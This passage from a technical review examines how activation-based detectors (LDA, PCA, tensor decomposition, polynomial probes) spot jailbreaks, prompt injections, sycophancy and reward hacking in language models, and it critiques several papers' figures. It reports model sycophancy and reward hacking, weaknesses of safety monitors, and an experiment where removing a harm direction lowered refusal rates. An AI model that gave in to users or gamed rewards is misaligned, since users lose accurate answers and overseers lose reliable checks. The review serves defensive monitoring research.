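The matrix to invert is now only k × k, but there is a realistic risk that the discarded directions separate the classes. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) reports that, in tests on three models and three datasets, the direction between factual and hallucinated answers accounted for less than 3% of total variance, yet removing it reduced detection to chance.

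A penalty on large weights plays the same role in logistic regression as ridge does in LDA. The probes in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* scored 0.952 (chance is 0.5) with this penalty, because the penalty suppressed noise in the roughly 4,000 other dimensions.

### When ignoring correlations is better

Ignoring all correlations can classify more accurately than full LDA. Bickel and Levina (2004), in *Some theory for Fisher's linear discriminant function, 'naive Bayes', and some alternatives*, compared the two rules for normally distributed classes with a shared covariance. For full LDA they used the Moore-Penrose inverse, which inverts the non-zero variances and ignores the directions with zero variance. They proved that as the ratio of dimensions to examples grows without limit, the worst-case error of this rule approaches 50%, the same as guessing. This happens because the examples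 span only a small part of the space, and most of the mean difference lies outside it. A random 610-dimensional subspace of a 4,096-dimensional space contains on average 15% of a vector's squared length.

*Fast rate of convergence in high dimensional linear discriminant analysis* (2009) reports that full LDA never reaches the best possible accuracy if the number of examples stays below a fixed fraction of the number of dimensions, however large both numbers become.

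The diagonal rule needs far fewer examples. Its worst-case accuracy approaches

Φ(c√K / (1 + K))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and c is the separation between the classes under ideal LDA. K describes how strong the correlations are. It is the largest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix divided by the smallest, so K = 1 means no correlations, and the diagonal rule is then as good as any. With the two-population example's separation of 2.24, the guarantee is 87% at K = 1 and 65% at K = 30. Bickel and Levina estimated K at about 30 for a set of leukaemia data in which the diagonal rule did much better than full LDA.

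In the eight requests from the previous section, the correlation between the two numbers is 0.8, which gives K = 1.8/0.2 = 9. The diagonal rule ignores the second number because its average is the same in both classes. The rule therefore achieves only 0.6 times the separation of LDA, which is the lowest ratio possible when K = 9.

If every pair of numbers has the same correlation, K grows with the number of dimensions. A correlation of just 0.1 among 4,096 numbers gives K ≈ 456 and a guarantee of 54%. Activations probably have a large K too, since a few directions hold most of their variance, so the theorem guarantees little for them.

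Two later papers dispute how far the case against using correlations extends. *A ROAD to Classification in High Dimensional Space* (2010) shows that, when the covariance is known, the diagonal rule matches LDA only if the mean difference is an eigenvector of the correlation matrix. In one of its examples, the diagonal rule has an error rate of 30.9% and LDA 6.7%. *Supervised Classification Using Sparse Fisher's LDA* (2013) raises an objection more relevant to safety detectors, that the proof against full LDA depends on the Moore-Penrose inverse and doesn't apply to covariance estimates with no zero-variance directions, such as ridge and Ledoit-Wolf.

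Even after the covariance is repaired, the estimated class means are still noisy. Fan and Fan showed that this noise alone can reduce the diagonal rule to guessing. Suppose the two informative numbers are rescaled to a variance of 1 and joined by 4,094 useless ones with the same variance. The engineer knows all the variances, so there is no covariance to estimate. The true difference between the class means has a squared length of 5. With 100 examples per class, estimation noise adds about 4,096 × (1/100 + 1/100) ≈ 82 to the squared length of the estimated difference, and accuracy drops to 61%.

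### HERALD from activations to verdict

HERALD is a complete detector that uses shrinkage. Mohammad and Bayazıt presented it at a workshop of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. No one appears to have independently replicated it so far, and they promise code only "upon acceptance".

At each layer l, HERALD fits an LDA direction wₗ to the last-token activations of the training prompts, using Ledoit-Wolf shrinkage. It then measures the cosine of the angle between this direction and the activation hₗ:

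pₗ = wₗᵀhₗ / (‖wₗ‖ ‖hₗ‖)

where ‖·‖ is a vector's length. The result lies between −1 and 1 and doesn't depend on the activation's size, which varies between layers and prompts. In a model with 32 layers, a prompt becomes a curve of 32 values. Seven features summarise the curve. The table computes them for a made-up model with four layers and the values 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4.

| Feature | Value |
|---|---|
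| Final value | 0.4 |
| Mean | 0.2 |
| Total rise, last value minus first | 0.4 |
| Curvature, average size of the change in slope | 0.1 |
| Monotonicity, share of steps that go up | 1 |
| Onset layer, the first above a threshold (here 0.25) | 3 |
| Value at the onset layer | 0.3 |

HERALD sets the onset threshold at the 90th percentile of the training values. A neural network with 32 hidden units maps the seven features to a classification. Its 288 parameters are 7 × 32 input weights, 32 biases and 32 output weights.

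### Scores, and claims that the tables contradict

Mohammad and Bayazıt trained HERALD on WildGuardMix, a collection of harmful and harmless prompts, for four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. They tested it on WildGuardMix and seven other benchmarks: Aegis, HarmBench, OpenAI Moderation, SimpleSafetyTests, ToxicChat, WildJailbreak and XSTest. The scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless prompts. For comparison, they ran four guard models, which are separate language models trained to classify prompts. The table includes the two strongest guard models.

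| Detector | Average of eight | WildJailbreak | ToxicChat | OpenAI Moderation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HERALD, Llama-3.1-8B | 86.3 | 95.8 | 64.9 | 69.5 |
| HERALD, Mistral-7B | 86.3 | 94.3 | 63.6 | 68.4 |
| HERALD, OLMo2-7B | 89.3 | 98.4 | 74.6 | 73.1 |
| HERALD, Qwen3-8B | 84.7 | 92.1 | 62.7 | 70.3 |
| ShieldGemma-2 | 84.4 | 96.9 | 71.8 | 76.1 |
| Llama-Guard-3-8B | 87.8 as printed | 96.4 | 78.9 | 81.5 |

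The printed average for Llama-Guard-3-8B is wrong. Its eight scores average 90.3, which puts it ahead of HERALD on every model. Several other statements in the paper are also inconsistent with its tables.

| Statement in the text | Figures in the tables |
|---|---|
| HERALD beats earlier activation-based methods by 2.3 to 4.1 points | 2.8 to 4.6 |
| It beats every guard model on WildJailbreak, whichever model it runs on | Only on OLMo2-7B |
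| It trails the best guard model on OpenAI Moderation by 2 to 4 points | 8.4 at best, 12.0 on Llama-3.1-8B |
| With 100 examples, it leads by more than 2 points on all models | 0.3 on Llama, 0.6 on OLMo2, 2.6 on Mistral |
| It loses 4 to 8 points when trained on a different dataset | Up to 12.7 |

The discussion section does give the correct figure of 8.4. Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026), in *HERALD*, their workshop slides, repeat both versions.

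HERALD's best result against the guard models is on WildJailbreak, which also shares source material with the training data. On 412 WildJailbreak prompts chosen to differ from that data, HERALD's lead on OLMo2-7B shrinks from 1.5 points to 0.9. Its false-positive rate on harmless prompts averages just over 1%, but the rate for Llama-3.1-8B on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, is 5.3%. At that rate, false alarms would outnumber true ones if unsafe requests were rare.

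### How much of the score is due to LDA?

Mohammad and Bayazıt replaced one part of HERALD at a time and measured the change in average F1.

| Direction at each layer | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | OLMo2-7B | With 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LDA, Ledoit-Wolf | 86.3 | 86.3 | 89.3 | 79.6 |
| LDA, ridge | 86.0 | 85.9 | 89.0 | 81.7 |
| LDA, diagonal covariance | 85.2 | 84.9 | 88.2 | 78.3 |
| LDA, raw inverse | 61.3 | 59.8 | 63.7 | 52.1 |
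| Mean difference | 85.8 | 85.5 | 88.5 | not reported |
| Random | 77.2 | 76.9 | 79.9 | not reported |

Very little of the score depends on LDA specifically. On Llama-3.1-8B, LDA beats random directions by 9.1 points, and the mean difference alone provides 8.6 of them. Correcting for within-class covariance adds the other 0.5, or 0.8 on the other two models. The diagonal correction, which ignores correlations, does worse than no correction. It also does worse than ridge and Ledoit-Wolf with only 100 examples, where ignoring correlations should be most likely to help.

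With full data, Ledoit-Wolf beats ridge by 0.3 or 0.4 points, which is below the paper's 0.5-point threshold for statistical significance. With 100 examples, ridge is better by 2.1 points, which contradicts the paper's claim that Ledoit-Wolf is particularly advantageous when data is scarce. The two methods differ only in the amount of shrinkage, so Ledoit-Wolf's automatic formula evidently gave a worse amount for this task than ridge's fixed λ of 0.01.

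The raw inverse does worse than random directions. The paper attributes this to having far fewer examples than dimensions, but its full training set has more than 10,000 examples for 4,096 dimensions, so an inverse should exist. Numerical error in inverting a nearly singular matrix may be responsible, though the paper doesn't test this.

The shape of the curve also helps a little. On Llama-3.1-8B, the final value alone scores 84.7 and the best single layer scores 85.5. A small recurrent network that reads all 32 values scores 85.7, which is 0.6 below the seven hand-made features.

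Two of the control results are suspiciously high. Random guessing on balanced classes would give a macro-F1 of about 50, yet random directions reach 77.2. Using the first token instead of the last gives 80.6. In these models a token's activation depends only on that token and the ones before it, so the first token's activation contains no information about the rest of the prompt. Either the first token predicts harm well across eight benchmarks, or a flaw in the data or the evaluation inflates the scores. Until someone reproduces these controls, HERALD's absolute scores are less trustworthy than its comparison between LDA and the mean difference.

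### Stability and kinds of harm

To check that the directions don't merely fit noise, Mohammad and Bayazıt refitted them on five random 80% subsets of the training data. The resulting directions had cosine similarities of 0.972 to 0.994. Any two subsets share about 80% of their examples, though, so they aren't independent as the paper describes them. For a plain mean difference, that overlap would produce a similarity of about 0.8 even if the data were pure noise, and a similarity of 0.97 would correspond to only about 0.78 between two non-overlapping halves of the data. Fitting on separate halves would be a stricter test.

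There is also some evidence that the model uses these directions. When the researchers removed the harm direction from Llama-3.1-8B's activations at one middle layer, its refusal rate on 200 jailbreak prompts fell from 94.5% to 61%. Doing the same at layer 4 lowered the rate only to 89%, and at layer 30 only to 88%. They didn't report removing a random direction at the middle layer, so part of the drop there could come from disturbing the activations, whatever the direction removed.

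The curves differ between kinds of harm. On Llama-3.1-8B, the onset layer is about 7 for jailbreaks and averages 9.1 for violence, 11.3 for cyberattacks and 14.2 for direct harmful requests. Mohammad and Bayazıt argue that the curve rises steadily for jailbreaks because they hide their intent in the early tokens and reveal it gradually. But the curve follows the last token through the layers, not the text from beginning to end. Their account also implies that the model should recognise direct requests earliest, but jailbreaks cross the threshold about seven layers before direct requests do. The directions may instead be responding to the distinctive style of jailbreak prompts.

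Social stereotypes are the hardest kind of harm for HERALD to distinguish. Their curves rise in 58% of steps, compared with 49% for harmless prompts and 83% for jailbreaks. Mohammad and Bayazıt conclude that one LDA direction per layer is not enough for such diffuse harms, and propose using several.

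## What do principal components and other projections keep or lose?

Principal component analysis (PCA) ignores labels, so it keeps the evidence of unsafe behaviour only if that behaviour causes a lot of variation in the activations. Engineers use it anyway because it needs no matrix inverse and reduces the compute needed for every later step.

### How PCA chooses its directions

PCA subtracts the overall mean from every activation and computes the covariance matrix C of the result. Along a direction w of length 1, the scores have variance wᵀCw. Maximising this with a Lagrange multiplier, as for LDA, gives

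Cw = λw

This is an ordinary eigenvalue problem, and λ is the variance along w. The first principal component is the eigenvector with the largest λ. Each later component has the largest variance among directions at right angles to the earlier ones. The eigenvalues add up to the total variance, so a component's share of the variance is its eigenvalue divided by that total. An engineer keeps the first k components and replaces each activation with its k scores.

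C combines the spread within classes and the gap between them. For two equally common classes, C = Σ + ¼δδᵀ, where Σ is the within-class covariance and δ the mean difference. The variance along any direction is then

v(1 + s²/4)

where v is the within-class variance and s is the separation, the gap between the class averages in standard deviations. LDA maximises s alone. PCA will choose a direction with a small s if v is large enough.

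In the two-population example, C has the rows (11.25, 1.5) and (1.5, 2), and its eigenvalues are 11.49 and 1.76. The first component is close to (1, 0.16), so projecting onto it gives almost the same result as keeping only the noisy first number.

| Direction | Share of total variance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.16), first component | 87% | 71% |
| (−0.16, 1), second component | 13% | 75% |
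| (1, 6), LDA | 21% | 87% |

Keeping only one component discards the better detector. No later classifier can then do better than a single threshold, because the projected classes are two bell curves of equal width. Keeping both components loses nothing, and LDA on the two scores gets back to 87%.

The PCA result also depends on units. If the engineer first rescales each number to a total variance of 1, the first component becomes (1, 2.37) in the original numbers and accuracy rises to 84%. LDA gives the same classifier with or without rescaling.

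In real activations, the largest variation often comes from something unrelated to safety. Azov, Rivlin and Shtar (2026), in *SALLIE*, plotted the first two components for three models that accept both text and images. The components mainly distinguished text from images, while attacks written as text overlapped heavily with harmless text. (Later sections cover choosing components that transfer to new data and fitting PCA to safe data only.)

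### Sycophancy in Gemma and Llama

*Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) reports that how much variance a safety-relevant direction holds differs greatly between two models. The paper studies models that give in when a user pushes back. In factual sycophancy, the model has corrected a false claim, the user replies with something like "That's plain wrong", and the model then accepts the claim. In opinion sycophancy, the model abandons a neutral position and adopts the user's opinion.

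For each subtype, the researchers collected 500 sycophantic and 500 non-sycophantic replies from each of Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B. GPT-5 labelled the replies, and a human agreed with 88 of 100 labels. The researchers fitted LDA to final-layer activations, removed the LDA direction and ran PCA on what was left. They also trained logistic regression probes on one subtype and tested them on the other.

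| | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance along the LDA direction | 0.1% | 84.7% |
| Share along the first component of the remainder | 46.6% | 13.0% |
| Separation along the LDA direction | 9.36 | 6.44 |
| AUROC, trained and tested on factual | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| AUROC, trained and tested on opinion | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| AUROC, trained on factual, tested on opinion | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| AUROC, trained on opinion, tested on factual | 0.87 | 0.70 |

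Taken at face value, the shares mean that one principal component would capture most of the sycophancy signal in Llama, while in Gemma PCA could keep 99% of the variance and still lose the signal. However, a direction with 0.1% of the variance might survive if PCA kept several hundred components, because with about 4,000 dimensions the average direction holds only 0.025%.

I would not lean on either percentage.

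The paper gives no formula for the shares, and they are hard to reconcile with its other results. Separations of 9.36 and 6.44 imply an AUROC of almost 1, but the probes' scores on held-out replies correspond to separations of only 1.9 to 2.9. This is probably because the researchers measured LDA on the same 2,000 examples they trained it on, and there were fewer examples than dimensions. The paper doesn't mention shrinkage, so Gemma's 0.1% may partly reflect overfitting.

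A different problem with Llama's 84.7% is that it seems too high given the probe results. Combined with a separation of 6.44, it implies that the gap between class means accounts for about 77% of all variance. Even projecting activations onto the difference between the class means, which hardly overfits with 2,000 examples, would then give an AUROC above 0.99. The probes reached only 0.91 and 0.92, though the paper doesn't say which layer they used. Mismatched units could explain this. Standard LDA software scales its scores to a within-class variance of 1. Dividing the variance of those scores by the total variance of the raw activations gives a ratio that depends on how large a model's activations are. If the researchers did this, the two percentages aren't comparable.

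The practical advice still holds despite these doubts, because the hallucination direction from the previous section also accounted for less than 3% of the variance. An engineer who applies PCA before fitting a detector should compare that detector on held-out data with one fitted to the full activations, instead of relying on the share of variance kept.

The results for the two subtypes don't depend on the variance shares. In Gemma, a probe trained on one subtype mostly works on the other. In Llama, the factual probe is only a little better than chance on opinions. Consistent with this, the cosine similarity between the subtypes' mean-difference directions is 0.84 in Gemma and −0.11 in Llama, at the middle layers where the researchers used them to change the models' behaviour. Yet a Llama probe trained on both subtypes scored 0.92 on each, so one direction can detect both if the training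 data includes both.

These results may partly reflect wording. A classifier that used only word frequencies in the replies reached 0.97 and 0.91 for Gemma and 0.88 and 0.84 for Llama. Sycophantic replies often contain phrases such as "You are absolutely right", which a detector can find without reading activations.

### PCA on reward-hacking features

Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, apply PCA to the output of a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns a dictionary of directions and describes each activation as a combination of a few of them. The dictionary has 8,000 entries, so the autoencoder's output is about twice as long as the original Llama activation, which has 4,096 numbers. The compression therefore comes from PCA, although the paper describes the autoencoder's output as lower-dimensional.

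The team gave Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Falcon3-7B two adapters each, which are small sets of added weights that change a model's behaviour. They trained one on ordinary instructions and the other on School of Reward Hacks, a dataset of answers that exploit flaws in how a task is scored. For each token, the monitor computes the dictionary features, standardises them, projects them with PCA and applies logistic regression. It averages the resulting probabilities over tokens and the last four layers, and flags a response if the average is at least 0.5.

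The researchers compared 2, 64 and 256 components. They plot accuracy without giving exact values, and report that more components separated the classes better at most layers of all three models. Keeping only two components therefore lost useful information, even though the two adapters were trained on very different data.

That accuracy is based on labels that record which adapter produced an activation, regardless of what the response did, so the classifier could succeed by recognising the effects of fine-tuning rather than reward hacking. A better test used new adapters trained on mixtures with 5% to 90% reward-hacking data, with GPT-4o judging each answer. On these and the fully reward-hacking adapter, F1 ranged from 0.76 to 0.96. The monitor also scored 1.000 on the ordinary adapter in all three models, which is hard to interpret because F1 for reward hacking is undefined when there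 is none.

### SALLIE's optional PCA

SALLIE, from the software company Intuit, detects jailbreaks and prompt injections, inputs that try to override an application's instructions. It takes the last token's activation at each layer, optionally compresses it with PCA, and finds the most similar activations in a labelled collection of about 65,000. The layer's score is the share of these neighbours that are malicious. SALLIE averages the scores over a range of layers and compares the result with a threshold.

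Azov and colleagues tried PCA with 64, 128, 256 and 512 components, as well as no PCA. They chose the setting that missed the fewest attacks on validation data while keeping false alarms to at most 0.1%.

| Model | Components for text | Components for images | F1, text | F1, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 64 | no PCA | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Phi-3.5-vision | 512 | no PCA | 0.79 | 0.96 |
| SmolVLM2-2.2B | 128 | no PCA | 0.57 | 0.44 |

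The selection procedure favoured PCA for text and rejected it for images, but the paper has no table comparing accuracy with and without it. The closest comparison is for images, using a shared setting that has 512 PCA components and a threshold adjusted for each model. This setting scored 0.99 on Phi-3.5, compared with 0.96 without PCA, and 0.71 on Gemma-3, compared with 0.83 without PCA. The range of layers also changed in both comparisons, so they can't isolate the effect of PCA.

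PCA's savings in search time and storage are much clearer. For images on Gemma-3, the uncompressed collection used 10.4 GB of storage and took 1,024 milliseconds to search. Reducing it to 64 components cut this to about 0.3 GB and less than 50 milliseconds, with nearly the same validation results. PCA saves so much here because a nearest-neighbour search compares each input with every stored example.

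Other choices, such as which tokens to use, can lose more information than PCA does. Without PCA, SALLIE on Gemma-3 missed all 140 image attacks from one benchmark when it used only the last token. Averaging over tokens instead reduced the miss rate on that benchmark to 24%, but raised the false alarm rate on text above 80%.

Azov and colleagues also tested an earlier detector, RCS-KCD, which learns a non-linear projection from labels. On Phi-3.5, it had a higher overall F1 than SALLIE (0.91 against 0.87), but it flagged 32% of harmless texts, while SALLIE flagged 0.5%. Its projection also depended heavily on the random starting point of training. On Gemma-3, three runs gave F1 scores for text of 0.94, 0.95 and 0.32. PCA avoids this instability because its solution can be computed directly.

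### Tensor decomposition

Taking the last token or an average discards most of a prompt before any projection begins. Tensor decomposition keeps every token. A tensor is a table with more than two dimensions, here prompts × tokens × activation numbers. The CP decomposition approximates each entry as

x(p, t, j) ≈ sum over r = 1 to R of a(p, r) × b(t, r) × c(j, r)

Each of the R patterns combines a profile over tokens, b, with a direction in activation space, c. The strength of pattern r in prompt p is a(p, r). Suppose one pattern has the token profile (0, 1) and the direction (3, 2). In a prompt where its strength is 2, the pattern contributes (0, 0) at the first token and (6, 4) at the second. A classifier receives only the R strengths.

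*Do Internal Layers of LLMs Reveal Patterns for Jailbreak Detection?* (Kadali and Papalexakis, 2025) builds a separate tensor for each selected layer, so its method doesn't combine information across layers. It uses 240 prompts for GPT-J, an older open model, and 400 for Mamba-2, which, unlike most LLMs, has no attention mechanism. The best F1 scores were 94.5% and 94.2%.

In their follow-up, *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) extended the method to eight models with R = 20. They describe F1 as consistently high but give the values only in plots. They also used the patterns to choose which layers to skip in a Llama model whose safety training had been removed. Skipping those layers stopped 78 of 100 jailbreak attempts, and 94 of 100 harmless prompts still got normal answers. Incoherent output counted as a stopped jailbreak, and the paper doesn't report how many of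 the 100 attempts would have succeeded without the skipping.

CP decomposition shares PCA's weakness of fitting the patterns that best reproduce the activations, whether or not they relate to harm. Its token profiles also refer to fixed positions, so prompts must be padded to a common length. If jailbreaks in the dataset are longer than harmless prompts, the strengths could encode length, and neither paper describes a check for this. The first study ran the decomposition before cross-validation, so the test prompts influenced the patterns. Neither study compares the method with PCA or an ordinary linear probe, so it is unclear whether the tensor method improves on either.

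### Why t-SNE plots are not evidence of separability

Both tensor papers show t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) plots in which jailbreaks and harmless prompts form separate groups, and describe the separation as clear. t-SNE converts distances between activations into probabilities that two points are neighbours. It then arranges the points in two dimensions so that their neighbour probabilities match the original ones as closely as possible.

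This method preserves small neighbourhoods but little else. The distances between groups and the sizes of groups have no reliable meaning, and both can change with the random starting positions or the number of neighbours considered. The method also gives no formula for placing a new prompt, so a detector can't use the plot.

A linear probe can fail even when a plot shows clearly separated groups. Suppose safe requests cluster tightly around (0, 0) and (10, 10), and unsafe ones around (0, 10) and (10, 0). A t-SNE plot would show four separate clusters, each of one class, but no straight line classifies more than 75% of the requests correctly. Groups can also form because prompts share a template, which is common among jailbreaks.

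A plot of the projection can hide important errors even when the classes are separable. The 2025 study plots layer 32 of Mamba-2, where four classifiers had F1 scores between 92.7% and 94.2%. Errors of several per cent are hard to see among 400 dots, but false alarms at that rate would outnumber real detections if attacks were rare.

Overlap in a plot is equally weak evidence that classes are inseparable. In the PCA plot by Baez and colleagues, Gemma's factual and opinion examples overlap, yet linear probes on the full activations separated them with an AUROC of 0.99 or higher. A classifier's score on held-out data is a better test of separability than these plots.

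### When a non-linear classifier helps

A non-linear classifier can help when class means are close but the classes differ in spread or consist of several clusters. In the earlier example with class A split into two halves, flagging any point whose second number, x₂, was outside −1.2 to 1.2 beat LDA. This rule is equivalent to x₂² > 1.44, so it needs only one squared term.

Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, build detectors from such terms. Their truncated polynomial classifier computes

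w₀ + wᵀx + sum over k = 2 to N, and r = 1 to R, of λₖᵣ(uₖᵣᵀx)ᵏ

The first two terms are a linear probe. Each higher degree k projects the activation x onto R learned directions uₖᵣ and raises the resulting scores to the power k. With N = 5 and R = 64, the classifier uses 256 directions in addition to the linear one. The linear probe is trained first and frozen, then the higher degrees are added one at a time. The classifier can stop after any degree if its prediction is confident enough. On Gemma-3-27B, stopping early gave nearly the accuracy of the full classifier with little more computation than the linear probe.

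The researchers trained on WildGuardMix, which has about 87,000 training prompts, and averaged activations over tokens. The table gives F1 on the test set as a percentage. The neural network has about as many parameters as the polynomial.

| Classifier | Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-30B | gpt-oss-20b | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 88.03 | 85.53 | 86.70 | 83.24 |
| Neural network | 88.49 | 85.48 | 87.86 | 83.77 |
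| Polynomial, degree 5 | 88.86 | 85.57 | 88.05 | 84.48 |

On average, the polynomial classifier scored 0.04 to 1.35 points higher than the linear probe. On Qwen3 it gained 1.85 points on validation data, but almost none of that gain carried over to the test set. All the classifiers lost roughly 9 to 13 points between validation and test, far more than the differences between them. For some categories of harm and some models, the gains were larger, with accuracy improving by up to 10%.

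Kadali and Papalexakis report a far bigger advantage for a nonlinear classifier, but their linear result looks unreliable. At one GPT-J layer, a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) scored 94.5% on the tensor features and a linear classifier scored 77.1%. The linear classifier scored exactly 77.1% at all six attention layers they tested, which suggests a problem such as badly scaled features. On the output of GPT-J's last layer, the linear classifier scored higher than the random forest, 93.3% to 90.4%.

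A linear probe is the safer default when there are only a few hundred labelled examples. Oldfield and colleagues didn't test their classifier on small datasets and expect it to need stronger regularisation there. At Llama-3.1-8B's width, the degree-5 version of their classifier would have about a million parameters, compared with 4,097 for a linear probe.

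## How well do a few dimensions detect known kinds of unsafe behaviour?

On public benchmarks, a detector that reduces each prompt to one number can rank a harmful request above a harmless one about 98% of the time. At a threshold that flags only 1% of harmless requests, the same detector misses about a fifth of the harmful ones, and detectors tested on harder benchmarks miss most of them. Part of the detectors' success may come from telltale words and sentence forms in the test data.

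### One direction from 200 prompts

The 98% comes from *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, by Isaac Llorente-Saguer. The study covers 12 small models, with 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters, from four families. Each family has three versions: base, instruction-tuned and "abliterated", meaning that its weights were edited to remove refusals. For each model, Llorente-Saguer fitted directions to 100 harmful prompts from AdvBench, a set of direct instructions to do harm, and 100 harmless prompts from Alpaca. Each prompt is represented by one vector, which contains the highest value of each of the d numbers across the prompt's tokens.

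It compares three ways of finding a direction from labelled prompts. The simplest is the mean difference. A method called Soft-AUC starts from the mean difference and adjusts it to rank the training prompts better, by maximising

U(w) = average over all pairs of σ(wᵀx₁ − wᵀx₂)

where x₁ is the activation of a harmful prompt, x₂ that of a harmless one, and σ a curve that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. If σ jumped straight from 0 to 1 whenever the harmful prompt scored higher, U would be the AUROC on the training prompts. A smooth curve has a slope that an optimiser can follow. The remaining method optimises in the same way but scores a prompt by the angle between its activation and the direction, so the activation's length has no effect.

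The test set has 670 harmful and 750 harmless prompts. Llorente-Saguer also ran four public safety classifiers on it.

| Detector | AUROC | Recall at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Soft-AUC direction, average of 12 models | 0.982 | 0.797 |
| Mean difference, average of 12 models | 0.975 | 0.706 |
| Angle, average of 12 models | 0.962 | 0.607 |
| WildGuard, 7 billion parameters | 0.998 | 0.996 |
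| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.994 | 0.932 |
| Latent Guard, an earlier activation probe | 0.959 | 0.576 |
| ShieldGemma, 9 billion parameters | 0.939 | 0.304 |

(The paper's list of contributions credits the mean difference with 0.982, but its results give that figure to Soft-AUC.)

On average, the Soft-AUC direction is only 9° from the mean-difference direction and its AUROC is 0.007 higher, but its recall on harmful prompts is 9 percentage points higher. These recall figures are imprecise because the threshold depends on the seven or eight highest-scoring harmless prompts. For one Qwen model, the 95% confidence interval for recall is 0.455 to 0.840.

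The two best guard models outperform every direction but are slower. A guard model takes 50 to 90 milliseconds per prompt, while the probe adds about 4 milliseconds if the monitored model is running anyway.

More than half of the harmful test prompts come from AdvBench, as does the fitting data. On the other two sources, HarmBench and JailbreakBench, AUROC against Alpaca falls from 0.992 to about 0.96. XSTest's 250 harmless prompts are worded like harmful ones, so they should be the hardest to recognise as harmless. This is true for ShieldGemma, which catches at least 80% of harmful prompts when the threshold is set on Alpaca but at most 31% when it is set on XSTest. The Soft-AUC direction, however, separates harmful prompts from XSTest more easily than from Alpaca, for all three harmful sources. One possible reason is that XSTest consists mostly of questions and AdvBench of commands, so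 the form of the sentence may help the detector.

The choice of tokens and prompt format also affects recall. In the four instruction-tuned models, using the last token of the chat-formatted prompt raised average recall from 0.813 to 0.908. Directions from the two pooling methods are about 73° apart, so there is little reason to treat either as the model's single "harm direction".

Llorente-Saguer also removed the mean-difference direction from the activations and fitted a new direction to what was left. Average AUROC in the instruction-tuned models fell to 0.598, and Llorente-Saguer concludes that the harm signal is concentrated along one direction. The drop is weak evidence for this, because removing the mean difference makes the two class means coincide in the fitting data. A linear score then has almost nothing left to use, even if the signal was originally spread over a thousand activation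 values.

### Why a high AUROC can go with poor recall

The two-population example has the same gap between AUROC and recall. Along the LDA direction (1, 6), safe requests average 0 with a standard deviation of 6.71, and AUROC is 0.94. In a normal distribution, 1% of values lie more than 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, so a 1% false-positive rate requires a threshold of about 15.6. Class A requests average 15, slightly below that threshold, so recall is only 46%. Along the mean-difference direction, AUROC is 0.84 and recall is just 18%.

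Real detectors can do worse than this calculation predicts. Sim and Park (2026, *Geometry-Lite*) tested detectors of harmful prompts on seven benchmarks and nine models with 1.2 to 70 billion parameters. They chose three of the benchmarks in advance as a hard subset. These three, BeaverTails, ToxicChat and PKU-SafeRLHF, contain real user messages and human judgements.

| Detector | AUROC | Recall at 1% false positives | Recall at 5% | Recall at 1%, hard subset |
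|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on the best single layer | 0.941 | 0.341 | 0.686 | 0.200 |
| Mean-difference scores from all layers | 0.911 | 0.280 | 0.574 | 0.188 |
| Logistic regression scores from all layers | 0.954 | 0.385 | 0.747 | 0.187 |
| Geometry-Lite | 0.955 | 0.409 | 0.750 | 0.206 |

Geometry-Lite detects 41% of unsafe prompts at a 1% false-positive rate. With its AUROC of 0.955, it would detect 53% if the scores for harmless and unsafe prompts formed two bell curves of equal width. The shortfall suggests that some harmless prompts get unusually high scores. If 1 request in 1,000 is unsafe, only about 4% of the requests it flags would be unsafe. On the hard subset, it misses four out of five unsafe prompts, and its lead over a single layer almost disappears.

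### Which parts of the geometry survive a change of benchmark

At every layer, Geometry-Lite measures in three ways whether the last prompt token's activation lies on the safe or the unsafe side. The first compares the activation's distances to the safe and unsafe class means. The second compares its average distances to the eight nearest safe and eight nearest unsafe training prompts. The third is the score of a logistic regression fitted at that layer.

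Each measurement gives a curve over the layers, and 13 numbers summarise each curve. Seven describe position, such as the final value and the share of layers on the unsafe side. Two describe movement towards the unsafe side, and four describe shape, such as where the curve first crosses the boundary. A final logistic regression classifies the resulting 39 numbers.

Sim and Park refitted the detector with only some of its parts to see which ones matter. They also trained it on six benchmarks and tested it on the seventh. The last two columns show the average results for the three hard benchmarks when each was left out of training.

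| Numbers used | AUROC, familiar benchmarks | AUROC, hard unfamiliar benchmarks | Recall at 5% false positives, hard unfamiliar benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 39 | 0.955 | 0.821 | 0.291 |
| Position only | 0.954 | 0.821 | 0.298 |
| Movement only | 0.900 | 0.781 | 0.272 |
| Shape only | 0.851 | 0.690 | 0.167 |
| Class means only | 0.883 | 0.837 | 0.375 |
| Nearest neighbours only | 0.942 | 0.789 | 0.202 |
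| Logistic regression only | 0.950 | 0.825 | 0.338 |

Position accounts for nearly all of the performance. Shape features like HERALD's add nothing here, and on unfamiliar benchmarks the full detector catches slightly fewer harmful prompts than one that uses position alone.

The class means are the weakest of the three measurements on familiar benchmarks and the strongest on hard unfamiliar ones. Sim and Park explain this as a trade-off between a sharp boundary and a stable one. As evidence, they report that logistic regression's gap between safe and unsafe scores, relative to their spread, shrinks from 2.80 on the training benchmarks to 0.85 on the hard unfamiliar ones. For the class means, they report a smaller drop, from 1.05 to 0.96. However, the 2.80 comes from the prompts used to fit the logistic regression, so ordinary overfitting inflates it. The two methods' AUROCs on unfamiliar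 benchmarks are close, at 0.825 and 0.837.

Llorente-Saguer's results don't necessarily contradict this. Soft-AUC did at least as well as the mean difference on the unfamiliar sources, but it starts from the mean difference and usually stays near it, while Sim and Park's logistic regression has nothing to keep it near the mean difference.

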